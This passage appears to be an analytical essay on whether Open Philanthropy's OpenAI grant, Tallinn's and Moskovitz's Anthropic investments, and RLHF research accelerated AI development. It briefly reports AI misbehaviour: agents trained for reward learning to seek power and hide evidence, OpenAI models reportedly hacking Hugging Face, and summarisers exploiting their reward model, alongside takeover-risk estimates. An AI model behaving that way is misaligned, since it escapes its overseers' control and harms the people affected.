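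Near the end of Karnofsky's term, the Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, which is harder to reconcile with the view that his board seat was a success. One forum commenter thought the departures were the biggest thing that went wrong at OpenAI and compared them to evaporative cooling: when the most worried people leave, those who remain are less worried on average, which gives the next worried person a reason to go. A director there to protect safety work would presumably have wanted to prevent that, but Karnofsky could hardly mediate a dispute when his wife was one of those leaving.

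Open Philanthropy then lost the seat because of the conflict of interest it had disclosed in 2017. Karnofsky stepped down, citing Daniela Amodei's role in launching Anthropic. That same year Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board. She resigned after the directors briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023 (Hetzner, 2024). Some people have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have owed Open Philanthropy a successor. Karnofsky told Patel that the seat had been for a few years, at a crucial early time.

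One commenter thought the grant was defensible and the real mistake was losing the board seat, which they considered among the most valuable things the safety community had. They were surprised that nobody had fought harder to keep it. But if Open Philanthropy only ever had the seat for a few years, it got what it paid for, which was influence over OpenAI while OpenAI was small. Most of the decisions its critics care about came later.

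An exchange in 2022 gives a small piece of evidence about how much Karnofsky could see from his board seat. Someone asked him about agreements in which departing OpenAI employees promised not to criticize the company. He replied that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them, and that he hadn't signed one. OpenAI did use them, and Christiano signed one when he left in 2021, the year Karnofsky's own term ended. Outside directors don't normally read exit paperwork, so Karnofsky's not knowing isn't damning. But a director with his purpose would have wanted to know if departing safety researchers were promising not to criticize the company, and a critic complained that he could easily have asked his contacts inside OpenAI once the subject had come up.

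### The 2024 demand for accountability

In 2024 a forum user argued that the people responsible for the grant should lose their influence. The argument had three premises:

1. It was becoming clear that OpenAI did not give safety proper priority over capabilities.
2. Anyone should have expected this, because people and companies rarely turn down enormous profits and power.
3. People who suffer no consequences for terrible decisions have no stake in making good ones.

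The user concluded that the people who had recommended the grant should never again have any part in AI safety decisions, and that others should re-examine every major decision those people had been involved in. The user named Karnofsky and Christiano.

The conclusion does not follow from the second premise, because the grant could have made OpenAI behave slightly less badly even if its bad behavior was predictable. One of the first replies pointed this out and asked why the grant in particular was bad. The user answered that the influence had achieved little, since the board had failed to remove Altman, and that OpenAI had been able to use the connection to look safe. The user added that, judging from conferences and job boards, the connection had also led people to work at OpenAI, and that $10 million a year was a lot for an organization of its size, so it might well have sped up its research.

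The third of these is more or less what Hoffman had predicted in 2017, and the effect could easily be larger than that of the money. Another commenter thought the many people who spent years working on capabilities at OpenAI were surely worth more to it than $30 million. But nobody counted how many of them joined because Open Philanthropy had seemed to approve, and plenty of engineers who had never heard of Open Philanthropy have wanted to work at OpenAI.

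The claim that the influence failed is weaker than it looks. When the directors dismissed Altman, prediction markets implied a good chance that he would not return. One respondent argued that if he had stayed out, the same critics would be calling the board seat a success, so they can't treat its failure as obvious from the start. That seems right to me as a point about judgment, but it is a weaker defense of the seat's net effect, since Altman did come back.

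Several people asked who had objected at the time, saying that if nobody had, there was no wiser group to hand decisions to. Hoffman had objected within weeks, and one commenter had argued publicly since 2018 that trying to influence the labs from the inside would fail, because the incentives were too strong and the conflicts of interest would cause harm of their own. Someone else responded to the point about conflicts of interest that OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017. The commenter replied that a small group of people still runs a nonprofit, and that the nonprofit form had given way as soon as it became inconvenient.

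The third premise drew a sharper reply, which was that Karnofsky and the others already had as large a stake as anyone can have, because they believed AI might kill them and everyone they knew. I expect a threat to reputation to work differently, since it is nearer and more certain than extinction. But one commenter doubted that anyone in 2017 would have changed course for fear of what a scattered field might think of them seven years later.

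Commenters disagreed most about how punishment would affect future decisions. One argument was that leaders who lose their positions whenever a bet turns out badly will stop making bold bets, and that nobody will punish them for missing good opportunities, because hardly anyone notices those. To avoid this, one person who made the argument suggested treating funders who waste money more gently than those who pay for something with a clear risk of serious harm. By that standard, the OpenAI grant needs more defending than an ordinary failure.

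Another commenter would judge leaders by how they treated opponents. By this standard, leaders who said a decision was close and that others could reasonably disagree may keep their positions after being wrong, but those who used their influence to make critics look stupid should not. Open Philanthropy does fairly well on paper, since it published its reasons, its doubts about OpenAI and the embarrassing facts about who lived with whom.

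Some wanted a no-blame investigation, like those hospitals and airlines use, because people who expect punishment hide what went wrong. The objection was that someone in charge would have to order it, and nobody on a forum has authority over Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy also funded much of the field that would have had to discipline it. One participant thought a public apology was more realistic. Another thought that trying to influence the labs from inside still looked pretty good, and was willing to defend the whole approach in debate.

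### Christiano makes the bet again

Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on September 9, 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he explained that AI might soon automate AI research, and that the improved systems would then do more of it. He thought the field could make more progress in algorithms within six months of full automation than it had in nearly a decade. Companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide evidence of what they have done. He expected that people would permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people could then die.

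He did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to make this risk acceptable. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the dangers. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and warned that these figures expressed his beliefs and didn't come from a precise model. He also said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Hoffman would probably answer that a famous safety researcher who joins a board endorses it a little, even if he writes that he doesn't.

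On paper, Christiano has more power than Karnofsky had. He sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general can require safety measures and halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The foundation also appoints the directors of the company that builds the models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

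But Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, as the OpenAI Foundation announced. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on that board, and critics have wondered whether a committee of part-time directors would stop a valuable release. A more basic problem, raised by one forum commenter, is that power over releases does little about models that are dangerous during training or internal use, which is when Christiano's own scenario of automated research would happen. The committee's authority to require other safety measures may therefore matter more than its power to halt a release.

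*OpenAI Report Card* (2026) is scathing about the timing. OpenAI had agreed to add, within a year, one director who served only on the foundation's board. It appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, which made two such directors out of 11. The appointment also came little more than a month after news broke that OpenAI's models had hacked the startup Hugging Face, and the critics thought it looked like public relations. That may be right, but OpenAI could have met its obligation by appointing someone much less alarmed about AI. Christiano could also be useful on the board whatever OpenAI's motive was.

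The appointment also limits Christiano's work outside OpenAI. He is a senior adviser at the US government's center for testing frontier AI models, and the OpenAI Foundation noted that he will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Any good he does on the committee has to be weighed against the government's loss of one of its best-qualified people for that work.

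### The price of a public voice

Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI, said he was sad and disappointed. He wrote that being affiliated with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with low integrity. He thought the main lesson of the past decade was how AI companies had captured so much of the safety community, and that people could learn it only by talking honestly about what those companies were doing. In his view, Christiano was committing not to do that by joining the board. Ngo also resigned from Constellation, a shared workplace for safety researchers in Berkeley, because he considered Christiano the biggest influence on its strategy.

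The non-disparagement agreement Christiano signed in 2021 gives this objection some force. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post, listed him among the former employees who might be bound by one. He was then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and the post argued that people can't credibly evaluate a company they have promised not to criticize. It invited anyone on the list who had no such agreement to say so publicly. Christiano didn't address the matter publicly until forum users pressed him about it after he joined the board.

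Christiano then confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement, and explained what had gone wrong and when. He said he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and held none now, so the company had no shares of his to threaten. He disputed a questioner's account of the agreement's legal and practical effect, which described it as a lifelong promise that also forbade interfering with OpenAI's relations with its staff and investors. The person who had worried that his silence showed he wouldn't blow the whistle found his explanation pretty reasonable. Even so, he had not told the public about the agreement for five years, though it bore directly on his independence.

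Another commenter defended the appointment as a division of labor, in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and talk sense to them, even if they lose their public voice, while others stay independent and say what they think. The commenter thought Christiano had already given up most of his voice when he went to work for the government. Somebody replied that it was crazy that people had to make this choice at all, and struggled to name anyone who had taken over Christiano's old role of writing often and independently about practical alignment. If the best-informed people keep taking seats, the independent side gets weaker.

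Two months later Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists for November 9 to 11. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that he also discussed the Hugging Face hack, an embarrassment for OpenAI.

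The coin flip is hard to reconcile with his figure of 15% in September. If full-speed development carries a 50% risk, a 30% chance of full speed already accounts for the whole 15%, leaving no risk from the slower scenarios. Yet he told the Toronto audience that the risk would stay exceptionally high even if governments slowed development. He had probably become more worried in the meantime.

His estimate of the risk of AI takeover within a year changed less than the headlines suggested. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying on a podcast that the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". His earlier estimate of 4% also fits that description because it is proportionally closer to 10% (2.5 times as high) than to 1% (a quarter as high). He added that the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers raced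 ahead without precautions.

In the same interview, Christiano said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. Otherwise, he argued, an adversary could steal the algorithms, and the companies could not then slow down for safety without falling behind. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Patel (2026) notes in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen.

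This counts against the prediction that a board seat would keep Christiano quiet. Few directors tell the public that the organization they oversee can't keep out amateurs and should suspend some of its most valuable research. But it answers only part of Ngo's objection. Christiano talked about risks and security across the industry as a whole, and Constantin reports that he didn't say where anyone at OpenAI stood on a pause. Ngo wanted people to speak openly about the companies' conduct and motives, which a director has good reasons to avoid discussing if he hopes to persuade his colleagues.

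He may not have long to persuade them. He thought fixing the security problem would take months, possibly up to a year, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. Karnofsky, by contrast, had four years on OpenAI's board while its models were still fairly harmless.

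## Whether the money was replaceable: Moskovitz, Tallinn and Wei Dai

Karnofsky defended the OpenAI grant mostly by pointing to what he could do on the board. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for it, has relied more on replaceability, the claim that someone else would have supplied the money, so giving it changed little. Tallinn says much the same about his investment in Anthropic. Wei Dai also had the chance to invest in Anthropic but turned it down.

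### Moskovitz on the OpenAI grant

Someone asked on the EA Forum what Open Philanthropy had done with its influence on OpenAI's board. Moskovitz, its funder, replied several times in the thread, *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*, no later than May 2024. The comments are certainly his, because they also appear in the forum's listing for him.

Moskovitz wasn't sure what he could legally say about Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, and remarked that it is hard to establish what difference any board member makes. He said in general terms that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to think about them. Another user remembered Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them.

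He was much more definite about the money. He thought the critics were assuming that OpenAI might never have started without Open Philanthropy, and he gave that effectively no chance. After going back to messages from around 2016 and talking it over with Karnofsky, he concluded that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash sooner, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019. Alternatively, the original funders might have promised more.

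The person he was talking to replied that most critics think OpenAI would still have existed without the grant, but with less money or on worse terms, which might have slowed it down. A board seat also seemed like a lot to give away, which suggested that OpenAI couldn't have raised the money on easier terms. Moskovitz, who has founded companies and sat on boards, said that young organizations routinely give seats to their big backers. As he remembered it, Altman's attitude had been that OpenAI would love to have Open Philanthropy along, "no worries if not". Asked whether this meant the grant had basically no effect on acceleration, Moskovitz said yes. He added, "My hope is we actually slowed acceleration by participating", and said he was quite skeptical that they had contributed to it.

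That hope is in some tension with the rest of his defense. If Altman really didn't mind whether Open Philanthropy joined, then its money was easy to replace, and it couldn't have got much by threatening to leave. Karnofsky could still have persuaded people, since that takes only a seat and good relations. But then any slowing came from his arguments, and nobody has said which decisions they changed.

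### How much could the grant have sped things up?

The replaceability argument is easier to check as a formula:

**expected speed-up = chance that no equal money would have come × delay without it**

The delay has to be a delay to AI as a whole. If OpenAI loses a year but Google carries on as before, the field loses less than a year. Here are two sets of numbers, both invented to show how the formula works:

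| Invented case | Chance that no equal money would have come | Delay without it | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly to Moskovitz | 5% | 6 months | 0.3 months, or about nine days |
| Friendly to his critics | 40% | 12 months | 4.8 months |

The second result is 16 times the first, mostly because of the chance rather than the delay, which is why the two sides argue so much about who else would have paid. Altman's relaxed attitude and the pledges from OpenAI's founders point to a low chance. On the delay, $30 million would have covered about eleven months at OpenAI's 2017 rate of spending, and less as its spending grew.

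If, as Moskovitz suggests, OpenAI would have turned to investors sooner without the grant, then the grant delayed its commercial phase and slowed the company down. I don't think this is strong evidence by itself. A company that raises money a year early has less to show investors and will probably raise less, and it isn't obvious whether that would have made OpenAI faster or slower over the following five years.

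A forum user suggested a scenario that the simple formula handles badly. OpenAI may have had to reach some level of success to attract the $1 billion Microsoft put into it in 2019, and the grant may have kept it going until it did. If so, a fairly small sum could have had a very large effect, because the delay without it would be the time it took some other lab to do what OpenAI did with Microsoft's money.

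Moskovitz asked why anyone should see this as all or nothing. With weaker results, OpenAI might have raised less money or sold shares at a lower price. It needed only $30 million, at any valuation, to replace the grant, and a model that attracts that much can be much less impressive than one that attracts $1 billion. In theory, OpenAI could also have drawn on the "up to $1B" its original funders had promised.

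The user answered that research at the frontier is messy, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a spectacular model. The $30 million grant buys 30 more draws. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, its chance of at least one success rises from 63% to 73%, which is a lot for one donor. If it could already afford 300, the extra draws add little more than one percentage point. The user accepted that the effect must be small if OpenAI had access to far more than $30 million. So the disagreement depends on how much of the promised billion OpenAI could have obtained, and Moskovitz's "in theory" suggests he wasn't sure either.

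He thought the urn was a bad analogy anyway. He had been on the board of Vicarious, an AI lab that did almost nothing but research for most of its life, and had watched it raise money many times. Each time, it needed only somebody excited about the story and some smaller milestones along the way. This is good evidence that a lab can survive without a breakthrough, but weaker evidence about Microsoft, because surviving on modest funding rounds is very different from having a billion dollars to spend on training.

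Moskovitz is probably right that the grant added little. The claim that it added nothing is harder to defend, because he can't rule out that the promised money would have come late, and even a small chance of a long delay gives the grant some expected effect.

### What Moskovitz has said since

In October 2025 Moskovitz sounded less settled. He had stepped down that year as chief executive of Asana, the work-management company he cofounded, partly to spend more time on philanthropy and AI safety. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, he said there was always a tension in supporting labs, because anyone who helps create capabilities may be creating dangerous ones. Even research into how models work can help make them stronger. He gave his role at Anthropic and his early gift to OpenAI as examples, called the tension "super real", and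 said he didn't feel very resolved about it.

When the interviewer suggested that the old alarm about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, now looked quaint, Moskovitz disagreed. He said researchers had never thought the model would take over the world. The danger was that it "accelerated the race, it was the starting gun". This bears on the OpenAI grant more than he seemed to notice, because OpenAI announced GPT-2 within the three years that Open Philanthropy's grant covered, while Karnofsky was on the board. If the money affected OpenAI's pace, it did so in the period when, by Moskovitz's account, the race began.

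Whether he judged badly at the time depends partly on what he then believed, which he described frankly. He had invested in AI since 2012 and at first dismissed the fear of it as science fiction. He assumed that people would develop powerful systems on isolated computers and switch them off if anything went wrong. He now calls that idea "so dumb", since the first thing companies do is connect their systems to the internet. In the GPT-2 era he still thought language models would never scale. He wrote down predictions, checked them later and found that he had been totally wrong. For someone who held those views in 2017, the risk of speeding up OpenAI would have looked small. But a lab that seemed unlikely to build powerful AI hardly needed a safety-minded director, so he must have been relying heavily on the judgment of Karnofsky and his staff.

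He has several interests in how people judge this. Besides his stake in Anthropic, he was a non-voting observer on its board. Asana sells features that run on the labs' models and charges for them partly by usage. He also said two of the top labs were Asana customers. When the interviewer asked whether Asana's rush into AI conflicted with his giving, he said it did only superficially. A disaster would hurt Asana and the labs too, he said, and going slower now was the better way to go fast.

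*One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article from November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He said AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down and stop racing. A spokesman said the couple had moved their stake, worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally from selling it. He declined to name the nonprofit.

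The transfer removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it may leave a milder one. If Moskovitz can direct where the proceeds go, he still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Outsiders can't tell whether he has that power without knowing which nonprofit received the transfer.

In his statement, he describes what he wanted from the investment but doesn't say what effect he thinks it had. Critics allege, roughly, that an investment meant to promote safety ended up promoting a race. He hasn't called either the OpenAI grant or the Anthropic investment a mistake in any statement found so far, and the closest he has come is saying that he is unresolved.

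Moskovitz reasons differently about another part of his giving. He stopped funding certain causes and communities that he no longer wanted to be associated with, and when people complained, he wrote that he cared about where his responsibility lay. He didn't want to wake up to find that somebody he loathed had a platform and that he had paid for it. "That fact matters to me", he wrote. He was glad for other donors to take over those grants, although the same people would then get the same money. By that standard, it would be no excuse that another funder would have paid OpenAI. He was talking about grants that had nothing to do with AI labs, and he may well see a difference between paying for something he despises and joining something he hopes to improve. But he clearly doesn't think donors are always free of responsibility when someone else would have given the money.

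### Tallinn's policy of investing and giving

Tallinn has defended his investments more systematically. He backed DeepMind before leading Anthropic's first large round. His Anthropic stake is reportedly worth about $18 billion (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*).

Tallinn doesn't justify his investment by the kind of influence Karnofsky hoped for. In November 2023, the month of Altman's brief dismissal, he expressed doubts about relying on governance schemes to keep AI companies in check. Anthropic has such a scheme too, so an investor with those doubts needs another reason for having invested.

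He gave one in a 2025 comment on LessWrong. People often asked him why he invested in AI if he was worried about it, and he said that they usually assumed, wrongly, that AI would not happen, or not nearly as fast, without him. He described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He was open to improving it, but he said any improvement had to take account of three things:

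1. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most of the worlds where he stayed out, venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies that OpenAI's former staff founded.
2. The richer he is, the more he gives away.
3. The world needs his giving more if AI progresses faster.

The third premise makes the policy a kind of insurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and that a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if it advances quickly. Shares in an AI company will be worth $1 billion if AI advances quickly and nothing if it advances slowly, while an ordinary portfolio will be worth $500 million either way. Both are worth $500 million on average, but the AI shares would do 50% more good on average because they pay out when the money is most useful.

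That works only if the investor can sell in time. A commenter asked Tallinn whether he had taken any profit out of Anthropic yet, and whether he expected to before it was too late. Tallinn agreed that this was a big constraint, and that his policy doesn't work well if powerful AI comes very soon. In the example, an investor who could sell only a quarter of the shares before the money stopped mattering would get 375 million units for them, much less than the ordinary portfolio would have provided.

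Tallinn has given away little compared with what he now holds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his grants, gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. He said about half of his giving doesn't appear on the page with those figures, so his total for 2024 may have been around $80 million, less than half a percent of $18 billion. Most of that wealth was on paper and hard to spend, and Anthropic's stock market listing should now make selling easier. Still, nearly all of the good that is supposed to justify the investment has yet to happen.

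What the money buys also matters. In a post that Tallinn commented on, one critic thought Tallinn's published priorities for restraining AI companies were much too soft. The priorities included liability laws, labels for AI output, a committee with the power to veto training runs, certified data centers, speed limits and a global off-switch. The critic liked the liability laws but thought most of the rest was complicated and easy for companies to get around, and noted that boards, trusts and committees had repeatedly failed to restrain the labs. They suggested paying local groups to oppose new data centers instead. Tallinn thanked them, said the priorities page was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and forwarded the criticism to the people drafting one.

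An EA Forum commenter worries that if most money for AI safety comes from people who got rich on Anthropic, it will go to technical research jobs rather than to people who want to fight the industry politically. Tallinn's own grants could turn out to be an exception, but the risk is real for the policy in general, because a donor who still holds shares in a company loses money when a campaign against it succeeds.

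### Was Anthropic's early money easy to replace?

The author also argued that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up if Tallinn and Moskovitz had not invested. Tallinn said that it certainly would not have, and that it could have raised as much from others, perhaps on better terms. He thought it plausible, but wasn't sure, that being able to point to investors who shared its concerns had helped the company recruit its first staff. As he understood it, the founders didn't want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. The author then accepted that in 2021 there was probably enough interest for Anthropic to raise a few hundred million dollars anyway.

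Most of Anthropic's early money came from people close to EA, including Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. This is a little awkward for Tallinn, who supposes that ordinary investors were eager to invest. He put the later purchase of non-voting shares by Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, at $500 million, which was 86% of the second round and 71% of the $704 million raised in the first two rounds together. The totals don't show whether ordinary investors were less eager than that or whether the founders turned them away, as he believes.

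If Tallinn is right about the founders' reasons, a venture capitalist could have supplied the same amount of money but would not have had the same effect on Anthropic. The company got funding from people who weren't pressing it for quick profits, and it had room to do research before it had a product. This can count in Tallinn's favor if it made the company more careful, or against him if it gave a very capable team time to build stronger models.

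Tallinn was also asked whether the safety work he paid for had made up for the extra competition between companies. He agreed that this was an open question and complained about "sign uncertainty", which means often being unable to tell whether an action's effect is good or bad. He said it comes up repeatedly when his fund discusses grants. So he is much less confident about the net effect of what he did than he is that Anthropic would have found the money.

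### When every investor is replaceable

Tallinn's one significant concession was to call the complaint about his investing "a fair criticism from the FDT perspective". People ordinarily work out what difference their choice makes by taking everyone else's choices as given. Under functional decision theory (FDT), they should instead choose as if they were also deciding for everyone who reasons the same way.

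Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten worried investors are each considering a tenth of a start-up's first round. If one drops out, somebody else will take that share, so each of them calculates a speed-up of zero and invests. If all ten drop out, there is a 30% chance that the company needs another year to find the money, so by the formula the ten together have sped it up by 3.6 months. Each investor calculated zero because they assumed the other nine would still invest. Under FDT, each of them should weigh the whole 3.6 months when deciding. Ngo similarly proposes that people should choose as if for many others at once.

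Tallinn noted that his policy was in line with those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, the charity he helped found, so he did have particular people in mind. But the argument has less force against him if his first premise is true. Venture capitalists mostly don't share his worries and wouldn't have followed his reasoning. If they would have funded Anthropic even after every worried investor had refused, the chance of a year's delay might be 5% rather than 30%, which would reduce the joint speed-up to about 18 days.

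The argument becomes stronger again if it includes workers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. If safety researchers had all refused to join, they would have been much harder to replace than an investor's money, which a venture capitalist could have supplied. Tallinn's critic had this in mind when writing that Anthropic could have lost much of its support if the whole community had turned against it. The critic would have preferred people to coordinate to stop any new company of this kind from starting, but recognized that the community would then have alienated Anthropic's founders and given up its influence on them and its share of the profits.

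None of this requires an unusual decision theory, because the people concerned knew each other and could have talked. Tallinn says he had a call about the investment with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI at around that time, though he doesn't say what they advised. He was also leading the round, which usually means agreeing the terms with the company and giving other investors confidence to join. If he had declined and explained why, some of the others might have declined as well.

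### Wei Dai's refusal

Tallinn brought up FDT because Wei Dai had recently mentioned turning down the chance to invest in Anthropic, and Tallinn took this as an example of somebody following the theory. Wei Dai, who has worked on theories of this kind for years, replied that he did not endorse using FDT here. He said that the state of the research left him very confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and that he mostly relied on standard game theory and common-sense ethics.

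Wei Dai's best guess was that human decisions have hardly any of the correlation that functional decision theory (FDT) needs. Investors who look alike still differ in their appetite for risk, ethics, views on AI and trust in other people, all of which affect what they do. He suspected that if somebody worked out the mathematics, the group whose decisions match a typical person's would be tiny, "basically just copies of oneself in other possible universes". Tallinn apologized for misdescribing Wei Dai. He said he used "FDT" loosely, to mean thinking about policies instead of single acts, and still thought that he and Wei Dai were similar enough for it to apply.

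Other commenters raised the same problem. One argued that a person who holds back only because of FDT can't affect people who don't believe in it, since they would have acted the same way regardless. Another thought that a weaker version of the theory, which allowed for people reasoning only partly alike, should do what people want from it. In the example of the ten investors, if each of the other nine had a one-in-five chance of reasoning the same way, an investor who held back should expect about two others to do so too. Whether that matters depends on how hard three shares are to replace.

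I think Wei Dai has the stronger theoretical argument. But Tallinn's looser version still holds, because you can ask what happens when many people adopt a policy without claiming that your own choice controls theirs. People routinely ask that question when they write laws and professional codes.

Wei Dai refused to invest in Anthropic mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and its views on safety, or to get personally involved in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that having money in Anthropic might bias what he thought and said in its favor.

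The second of these reasons holds even if the money was completely replaceable, because Wei Dai could still refuse to take part in something he thought was wrong. The worry about bias also holds, because owning the shares could distort an investor's judgment whether or not someone else would have bought them in his place.

A forum user asked whether he regretted refusing, given how much good he could do with 350 times the money. He said no, partly because he finds it hard to identify people or projects that he can be confident won't do more harm than good. He wrote that well-meaning people often make things worse, and gave Anthropic as an example. He also has trouble finding anyone who shares enough of his views for him to trust their strategy. When MIRI was trying to build a safe AI, he thought it should be pushing for a pause. Now that it is pushing for one, he worries that it is too confident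 that AI will be misaligned and pays too little attention to other dangers, which could cause a backlash if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. He had often regretted directing resources to other people.

That challenges Tallinn's second and third premises, which both assume that more money for safety does more good. If the average grant does no good, 350 times as much money also does no good, and if the average grant does harm, the extra money makes things worse. Wei Dai thought investing in Anthropic in order to give was justified only if the giving was clearly beneficial, and his experience suggested that its effect was unclear or even negative.

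Few donors to any cause could meet Wei Dai's standard, and it has a drawback that he doesn't discuss in that reply. If Tallinn is right that Anthropic could always find investors, then the shares Wei Dai refused went to somebody else, who may have spent the gains on luxuries. That was no worse than his owning them only if he couldn't have found any good use for the money, even by holding it until one turned up, though he had only his own record to judge by, and it wasn't encouraging.

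### Endorsement and the freedom to criticize

Tallinn's critic on LessWrong made two further objections that apply even if the money was replaceable. The first was that money from someone well known for worrying about AI looks like an endorsement, which is much like Hoffman's complaint about the OpenAI grant. The second was that an investor may later find it socially harder to criticize the company publicly.

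Tallinn agreed with the first, and said that signaling approval had given him pause at the time as well. But a world in which he had declined didn't seem obviously better to him, though he allowed that the difference might not have shown yet. His remark about recruiting suggests that hiring is one place to look for a difference. If some safety researchers joined Anthropic because Tallinn and Moskovitz had backed it, the endorsement may have helped the company more than the money did, and another investor's money wouldn't have come with that endorsement. Nobody seems to have asked the early staff whether the backing influenced their decision to join.

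The critic suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers thinking of working there would know what to watch for. Tallinn didn't respond to this directly, but said it was extremely rare, outside AI, for anyone to worry that a start-up might do more harm than good. He thought this explained why venture capitalists tend to deny that AI is dangerous. He had once heard leading technology executives say they wanted to create lots of "externalities", economists' term for effects on outsiders, as if these could only be good. That may all be true of other investors, but Tallinn did have such worries, so a list of them would have been useful.

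On the second objection, recent events support the investors. In December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if humans failed to keep AI under control. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called for a halt to training new models but would let people keep using the current ones. AI was already helping to build more AI, he said, and "that process needs to stop". He even welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, although saying so went against his financial interest as a shareholder.

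Moskovitz has moved in the same direction, if less far. In the Stratechery interview he described the people who wanted a pause as one subgroup of EA and made clear that he hadn't joined them. Thirteen months later, on the day Anthropic went public, he told the company by name to slow down. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company was still trying to create a "race to the top on safety", in which rivals compete to be careful, so it evidently doesn't share Moskovitz's current view that racing and safety are opposites.

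Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Neither investor has said anything like that, and perhaps neither believes it. Neither has said whether he held anything back. If owning shares made either of them say less, it would have mattered most between 2021 and 2025, when Anthropic was smaller and had more reason to listen. By the time they spoke, it had more than 5,000 employees and could raise over $80 billion from the stock market in a day.

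## Safety research that improved the product: Christiano on RLHF

Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, years before he joined its foundation's board. He meant it as a first step toward keeping powerful AI under human control. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano says somebody else would have come up with RLHF a bit later, much as some investors think somebody else would have put up the same money.

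### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This makes it good at continuing documents, which isn't the same as being helpful. If somebody types in a question, it may continue with four more questions, as though it were writing an exam. RLHF trains it further:

1. The model writes two or more answers to a request, and a person chooses the better one. Researchers collect many thousands of these choices.
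2. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the usual version, the scores translate into a probability. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

**1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

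so equal scores mean 50%, a one-point lead means 73% and a two-point lead means 88%. The reward model is there mainly to save money, because the last step uses far more answers than anyone could pay people to read.

The reward model also makes mistakes, and a language model trained hard enough against it will exploit them. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the language model drifts from its earlier behavior. In 2020 a team at OpenAI trained models to summarize text with penalties of different sizes and asked people to judge the results. People preferred the summaries from models that had drifted a little, but with further drift their ratings fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. Some summaries from the models that drifted furthest contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

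### Why safety researchers wanted it

Christiano (2023) says in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that his basic view since 2015 has been that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people can't easily judge a plan they don't understand, and because an AI might behave well until it could seize power, when low ratings would come too late.

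His own remedy was iterated amplification, in which people use AI helpers to break a hard question into easier ones. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, preferred debate, in which two AIs argue and a person picks the winner. Both ideas rely on training a model with expensive human judgments, and most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 thought that was impractical. They weren't interested in what would go wrong with a method they didn't expect to work, so Christiano set out to make the method work.

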